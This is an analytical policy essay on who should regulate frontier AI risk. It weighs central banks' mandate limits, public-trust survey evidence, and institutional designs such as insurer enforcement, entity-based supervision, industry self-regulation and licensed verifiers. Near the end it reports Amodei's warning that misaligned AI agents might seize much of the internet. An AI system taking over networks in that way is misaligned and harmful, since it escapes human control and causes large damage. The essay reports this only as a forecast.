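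Cost-benefit analysis does not by itself limit what officials can justify. At the American figure of $12.5 million per death, the deaths of 8 billion people would count as a loss of $100 quadrillion, even ignoring future generations. A policy that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would then be worth $100 billion, and one that lowered it by one in a billion would be worth $100 million. No one can measure such small changes in risk, so an official could justify almost any policy by claiming that it produces one.

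War finance suggests that emergency powers can outlast the emergency. From 1942 the Federal Reserve held down the government's borrowing costs at the Treasury's request, and it did not regain its independence until March 1951, more than five years after the war ended. Elected leaders had declared that war, and its end was clear. With AI, nobody could say when the danger had passed, because developers would keep building new models.

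Tucker's rules for emergencies set procedural limits on agencies. Legislators should decide before a crisis what happens if an agency reaches the end of its legal powers. Only the legislature, or ministers using powers it has given them, may extend the agency's authority, and the extension must be formal and public. Even when an agency has the legal power to do something nobody had contemplated, it should consult elected politicians first. Tucker thinks the ECB should have done this. On the podcast *Capitalisn't* he said that judgements at the boundaries "must be made by elected people".

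Legislatures can act quickly in an emergency, though supporters of emergency action may argue that they are too slow. In March 2020, about two weeks after the World Health Organization declared Covid a pandemic, Congress made up to $454 billion available to support Federal Reserve lending. A danger that builds up gradually creates less urgency, and legislators might debate AI for years and pass nothing. Even then, a supervisor that acted because it disliked their decision would be overruling them. Its best course would be to tell legislators what it knew, in public as far as possible, and ask for the power to act.

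Tucker would restrict even that advice. He thinks central bankers may comment on wider policy only where it is clearly and closely connected to their mandate. Under this rule Bailey could properly warn G20 ministers about AI's risks to the financial system, but his reference to risks "beyond" it is harder to defend.

### What the public thinks

Surveys about central banks and climate change offer some evidence of how people react when a financial authority takes on a new aim. The most favourable result comes from Germany, where *The ECB's climate activities and public trust* (Eickmeier and Petersen, 2024) used a Bundesbank survey of 4,151 households from June 2023. After being told about the ECB's climate work, 69% of households said it strengthened their trust in the ECB, though only 8% said it did so greatly. About 20% worried about the ECB's independence and 17% about price stability,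 while 23% thought climate work helped the ECB achieve its original objectives.

The question probably inflated the 69% figure. Respondents could say that the work strengthened or weakened their trust, but not that it made no difference, and they could choose "don't know" only after skipping the question. The survey had also told them that the ECB would act "within the scope of its mandate", which critics dispute. Only 30% already knew about the climate work.

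*Green Central Bank Measures and Public Trust* (Horváth, Kolozsi and colleagues, 2025) reports a Hungarian survey of 1,000 adults. Most said that their trust in Hungary's central bank would not change if it took environmental measures, while 37% expected to trust it more and 6% expected to trust it less. Most wanted the bank to help fight climate change only if this did not endanger its inflation target or the stability of banks. The central bank commissioned the survey, and respondents knew little about the bank's tasks.

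Randomised experiments, which give different information to similar groups, have found smaller effects. In a European consumer survey, Ehrmann, Georgarakos and colleagues found that explaining the ECB's inflation target made the bank's promises more credible, but adding its climate commitments made no further difference. Lena Dräger and Giang Nghiem found no immediate gain in trust among German households, though Horváth and colleagues note that a gain appeared when Dräger and Nghiem repeated the questions three months later.

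In experiments reported in *When Central Banks Go Green* (Bremer, Chwieroth and Mancosu, 2026), people in Germany and the Netherlands were more willing to support large bond purchases if the central bank attached environmental conditions. Their support fell when they read objections, and objections about price stability and democratic legitimacy reduced it more than objections about lost jobs or falling asset values. People with the most trust in the central bank changed their minds most readily, in both directions.

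The public therefore seems to tolerate wider aims, and even to welcome them a little, as long as the main job doesn't suffer. So supervisors have little reason to fear an immediate backlash over AI, but public support doesn't settle whether they have the authority to act. People may support any institution that promises to tackle a problem they worry about, without considering which institution ought to decide. King worried that central bankers would find such approval attractive.

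### The risk to monetary independence

In most countries the institution that supervises banks or watches over financial stability also sets interest rates. If its work on AI made enemies, they might try to control it, which would also give politicians more influence over interest rates. King recalls that the extra interest investors demanded on long-term British government debt fell sharply when the government announced the Bank of England's independence in May 1997.

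Losing some of that benefit would be expensive. An extra 0.1 percentage points of interest on roughly £3 trillion of British government debt would cost £3 billion a year once the government had refinanced it all. Even a one-in-ten chance of this would mean an expected cost of £300 million a year, more than the yearly cost of the safety measure in the earlier example.

King warned in June 2021 that political tasks such as addressing climate change could make central banks slow to respond to inflation, and British inflation later peaked at 11.1%. His 2024 account put more weight on a lack of dissent and on forecasting models that ignored the money supply. He also said that the Federal Reserve had made the same mistake, although it had done far less on climate than the Bank of England. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the green remit delayed the Bank's response to inflation.

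Abandoning climate work has not protected the Federal Reserve from political pressure either. Seven months after the Fed left the international climate network, President Trump tried to remove Fed governor Lisa Cook over allegations about her mortgage. He had been demanding lower interest rates for months. The ECB did much more on climate and kept its independence, which the EU treaties protect. Politicians who want cheaper credit seem to put pressure on central banks whatever their climate policy.

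Power over AI could strengthen the motive to politicize central bank appointments. Cochrane predicted that if the ECB took up climate policy, governments would choose its next president for views on green subsidies instead of interest rates. If a central bank governor could affect when a frontier model reached the market, AI companies and their opponents would have billions of dollars at stake in who got the job. US courts might also protect the Federal Reserve's independence less, since the Supreme Court left open, in a footnote in *Trump v. Cook*, whether the Fed could take on powers remote from monetary policy.

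Tucker would limit the damage by giving each mission its own committee and having most members serve on only one. The Bank of England already has separate committees for interest rates, financial stability and supervision, but the governor chairs all three, so a dispute over AI could still involve the person who leads decisions on interest rates.

Compulsory insurance would carry less of this risk in the United States, where state commissioners supervise insurers and have no role in setting interest rates. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England, supervises insurers. If an insurer there refused to cover a developer, the developer might complain first to an institution that also sets interest rates.

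## What a legislature could authorise, and the alternatives

Cochrane would accept a central bank working on climate change if elected politicians explicitly gave it the task, and legislators could give it a similar task for AI. But a statute can make a body responsible for a risk without settling how much of that risk the public should accept, and proposals for governing frontier AI differ mainly in who decides that.

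### A narrow duty for financial regulators

The smallest change would be for Congress to write into law roughly what bank supervisors already do about AI-assisted hacking. Congress could direct the bank regulators to reduce the risk that AI systems ruin financial firms or interrupt payments. The regulators could demand information from any developer whose models large banks depend on, but could not use that power to influence which models a company trains or releases. They would report to Congress every year, and the duty would end after five years unless Congress renewed it.

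Existing law does not go this far. Since 2010, a council of American regulators has been able to place a non-bank company under Federal Reserve supervision if its distress could threaten financial stability. To qualify, the company must get at least 85% of its revenue from financial activities or hold at least 85% of its assets in them, which rules out OpenAI and Anthropic.

An expiry date makes legislators look at a power again. Congress put one in the 2002 terrorism insurance law and has renewed the programme four times, twice raising insurers' share of the losses. But a useful power can also lapse through neglect. The regulator of American credit unions lost its authority over technology suppliers that way in 2001 and has never got it back.

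A law like this would settle whether supervisors may act on AI, but only for harm to finance, so the engineered disease from the earlier example would remain almost entirely outside it. An examiner checking a developer's security might come across evidence that a model could help someone make a pathogen, and confidentiality rules could stop the examiner from telling anyone able to act on it. The statute should therefore specify which agency must receive such evidence. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models.

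### A public standard with private enforcement

Legislators who wanted to address deaths as well as bank losses could create an AI authority to write the safety standard and have insurers or lenders only check compliance. Congress did something similar for floods in 1973. Federal officials map the areas at risk, and where federal flood insurance is available, a regulated lender may not write a mortgage on a building in a mapped area unless the owner buys flood cover. Lenders do not decide which areas are mapped. For AI, the authority would certify a developer's safety programme, and no insurer could issue the compulsory policy without seeing the certificate.

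Lenders have not enforced the flood rule especially well. Erwann Michel-Kerjan and two colleagues studied American flood policies from 2001 to 2009 and found that households typically kept them for only two to four years, although mortgages last much longer. AI developers with tens of billions in cash don't need a lender. With so few developers, the authority could check the certificates itself, so private enforcers would be useful only if they added something, such as an insurer's inspectors and its own money at risk.

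Gabriel Weil, the law professor who proposed punitive damages for near misses, would give insurers much more to decide. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes that the government set the minimum cover and check that insurers are solvent, while insurers judge which developers are safe. A policy would cover a developer for a year, and a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights would trigger a reassessment. Developers whose systems were hard to evaluate would pay higher premiums.

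Weil sees an advantage in his insurance plan because the government would need no expertise in AI, but this also means that elected politicians would decide only the amount of cover. He concedes that premiums would barely reflect the most extreme catastrophes. He wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and he wants public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out. His plan therefore also needs a public authority for the harms that matter most here.

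### A supervisor for whole companies

A legislature could also regulate AI companies directly instead of acting through financial regulators, lenders and insurers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should regulate large AI companies themselves, the way much banking and insurance law regulates firms, rather than particular models or uses.

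Their case begins with the difficulty of defining a dangerous model. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute. In the same month as the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below that threshold. Legislators would also have to decide whether to count the operations in training runs that fail and restart, or those a developer uses to generate training data with another model.

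Some dangers, such as a foreign government stealing an algorithm or a disloyal employee sabotaging the monitoring system, do not come from any one model, so a law could apply to the company as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year or plans to do so this year.

That trigger would exempt nearly all start-ups, unlike a low compute threshold. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10^25 operations would then cost about $14 million, which many start-ups can afford.

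A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion, but banking law already has tests for common control, and with so few companies the split would be easy to spot. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that, beyond hardening critical infrastructure, they have no very good answer to another objection, that dangerous abilities could spread to companies far behind the frontier.

They also take no position on what the law should require, and the options they cover range from publishing information to inspections as intensive as a nuclear plant's. The legal scholar Peter Wills has argued for something near the strict end, continuous supervision of the kind large banks get. He would let an AI supervisor prohibit, delay, modify or reverse the release of a model. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank groups. Assigning 20 people to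 each of five AI developers would take a staff of 100. At $400,000 per person, they would cost $40 million a year, or $8 million per developer, which fees could cover.

Supervisors who spend years with one company may come to adopt its views, and because they keep its information confidential, outsiders can't easily tell when this has happened. Wills's remedies include moving staff to another company at least every five years, making them wait before taking a job with a company they supervised, and examining the same question at several companies at once.

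A new AI agency would have the clearest line of responsibility of all the designs. But after *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss its head for blocking a popular model, so Congress may be unable to give the agency the insulation from politics that is the best argument for delegating. The British Parliament could still provide that insulation.

### Self-regulation under a public agency

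A private body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), writes rules for American stockbrokers. Nearly every brokerage must join FINRA, which examines more than 3,000 firms and can fine or expel them. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees its rules and hears appeals from its decisions.

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes an equivalent for frontier AI. Congress would create a supervising agency, which would recognise the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, as the body that writes the rules. Congress would also make membership compulsory for the largest developers. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run further tests before release. A developer that released the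 model without them would face fines and a suspension of the model. Small updates to the tests could take effect at once, though the agency could reverse them, and larger changes would take months.

The proposal is attractive mainly because it deals with the race between developers. Thomas notes that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in keeping it while competitors pressed ahead. If every developer had to follow the same rule, none would lose customers by following it, and the statute would protect their cooperation from antitrust law.

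Keeping the industry from controlling the board is harder. FINRA's board must have a majority of directors from outside the industry. Thomas would give each AI company a seat, so a body with 12 member companies would need 13 independent directors for a majority, and few people understand frontier models without depending on the industry. He argues, correctly, that a dozen companies are easier to watch than 3,000 brokers, but they would also find it easier to agree among themselves.

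FINRA is fighting a challenge to its constitutional position. American courts let private bodies help to regulate only if a public agency keeps control, a rule called the private nondelegation doctrine. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities, a Utah broker, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would probably have destroyed the firm before any public official had looked at the case. Earlier that year another appeals court objected to the enforcement powers that Congress had given a private horse-racing authority, while other courts upheld the same law. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to reconsider those cases.

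With this doctrine in mind, Thomas gives the supervising agency the final say over rules and enforcement. The Alpine ruling suggests that the agency would also have to approve any penalty that could ruin a company before it took effect, and suspending a start-up's only model might be such a penalty. The agency could approve a suspension within hours only if it employed people able to judge the evidence, although using the industry's experts was supposed to spare the government from hiring its own.

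### Licensed verifiers

Under a design that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls regulatory markets, the government lists the outcomes it wants and licenses private organisations that compete to certify that developers achieve them. Weil reports that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers who report to federal overseers. Weil also reports that Connecticut's voluntary scheme is going ahead, but that California's SB 813 failed in this year's session.

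He objects that developers would choose and pay the verifiers. Before the 2008 crisis, issuers of securities shopped around for the credit-rating agency that would give the highest rating, and the agencies competed by being lenient. Government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but it would need the expertise to second-guess the verifier's tests, and the scheme assumes government lacks that expertise.

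Supporters point to Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods and charges their manufacturers. Weil replies that fire insurers, who paid when buildings burned, backed it when it began in 1894. Today's arrangement works because people buying a toaster care whether it will electrocute them, but most victims of an AI catastrophe would never have been customers.

There is good evidence that the way auditors are hired matters. In Gujarat, India, factories used to pick and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors kept reporting readings just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two colleagues ran an experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors, who were paid a fixed fee from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories polluted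 less.

An AI authority could assign and pay verifiers in the same way, which would address much of Weil's objection without involving insurers. But the Gujarat researchers could check a reading by having the same chimney measured again, and no comparable test can yet show whether a verifier was right to call a model safe. Reform may also stall politically. Congress told the SEC in 2010 to study assigning rating agencies to issuers, and the SEC has never required such assignments.

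### How the designs compare

The table assumes American law after *Slaughter*.

| Design | Who decides how much risk is acceptable | Who can remove them | Appeal | Harms covered | Speed of rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow duty for financial regulators | Congress sets the duty, regulators apply it | The president, but Federal Reserve governors only for cause | Courts | Losses and disruption in finance | Weeks for guidance, a year or so for rules |
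| AI authority, enforced by insurers | The authority, within limits Congress sets | Probably the president | The authority, then courts | Whatever the statute lists | Months to a year or more |
| Dedicated supervisor | The supervisor, company by company | Probably the president | The supervisor, then courts | Harm from anything the company does, if the statute allows | Days for an order to one company |
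| Self-regulatory body | The industry board proposes, the agency approves | The members or the agency, depending on the seat | The body, the agency, then courts | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | At once for small changes, months for large ones |
| Licensed verifiers | Government sets outcomes, verifiers judge whether a developer meets them | Government, by revoking a licence | In practice, another verifier | Whatever outcomes the statute lists | As fast as verifiers change their tests |

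The faster options here are mostly less accountable. The verifiers could change their tests very quickly, but a member of the public who disagreed could complain only to the licensing office. A dedicated supervisor comes closest to being both fast and accountable, but it would give a few officials a great deal of discretion.

### The proposals of late 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has moved towards supporting a dedicated supervisor. In September he called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, citing bank supervision as the precedent. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking scholar and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, thought the comparison failed. Bank examiners can halt a line of business, limit a bank's growth or force out its managers, whereas Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”* (2026),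 a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. She added that if the company chose the evaluators and could ignore them, they would amount to an internal compliance department.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, moves partly towards her position. Its plan has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, Amodei prefers limits based on what a model can do to caps on computing power, and wants federal law to leave states free to be stricter in most areas. He still opposes a general pause.

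Under the proposed speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes to pressure from investors and competitors. That pressure is also an argument for a law, since a company that waited 90 days alone would let its rivals get ahead.

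David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of risk assessments and audits, but makers of small custom models can't (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). In October he had made a similar complaint about a draft bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations, which he said Anthropic had written (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

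He was right to worry about that threshold, given what 10^25 operations cost. The objection is weaker against a law that covers only companies spending $1 billion a year, but such a law would miss the small downloadable models that worry many safety advocates.

In a second kind of capture, the regulated companies write the parts of the law they care about and leave the rest vague. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found this in a framework OpenAI proposed in June, which explained how federal law would override state law far more fully than how to measure risk or who would assess it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's point that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the company winning the race should set its speed. Legislators can use a developer's ideas, provided they choose the thresholds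 and the assessors themselves.

It is uncertain whether Congress will do so. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. But President Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Londono (2026) sees the veto as a reason for Congress to settle on light regulation, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in September that making AI safe was the companies' responsibility. The developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month.

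On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global pact under which humans always keep control of AI, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed it. A parliamentary committee had asked for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Until Parliament passes a bill, British financial regulators have no AI statute to enforce.

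### If legislators do not act in time

Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might seize much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The new Congress first meets in January 2027. If it passed a law by June and an agency took a year to write the rules, they would take effect in June 2028, nine months after the end of the period he warned about. Amodei's forecast could easily be wrong, and he runs a company with a stake in how the public sees AI, but that timetable should still worry anyone who takes catastrophic risk seriously.

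The delay is a good reason for financial supervisors to use all the powers they have over banks and their AI suppliers, and to tell legislators publicly which powers they lack. If this also makes models harder to steal, that would be a welcome side effect.

Legislative inaction does not justify financial supervisors demanding pathogen tests of AI models in the name of credit risk. Congress and Parliament know about the danger and have so far chosen to do little. A supervisor who overrode that choice for a good cause would set a precedent that others could use for worse ones.

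Private insurers and lenders have more freedom, because a company may refuse business on its own judgement. An insurer needs no statute to decline any developer that won't report incidents, provided it decides alone. If insurers agreed to refuse such developers, they would risk antitrust threats like those that broke up the net-zero insurance alliance. If an official privately pressured them to refuse, the decision would no longer really be theirs.

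Legislators could act faster by taking narrower steps. A letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website asks frontier developers to negotiate a joint framework for slowing down, with outside verification, while governments work on laws. Congress could also pass a short standby law that lets an official suspend a model for, say, 30 days after a serious incident, subject to court review.

Financial law has a precedent for the safeguards. Since 2010 the Federal Reserve has needed the Treasury secretary's approval to set up an emergency lending programme, and must report to Congress within seven days. For AI, the official proposing the suspension would have to distinguish dangerous models from merely powerful ones, so the power would belong with the people who test models rather than with a bank supervisor.
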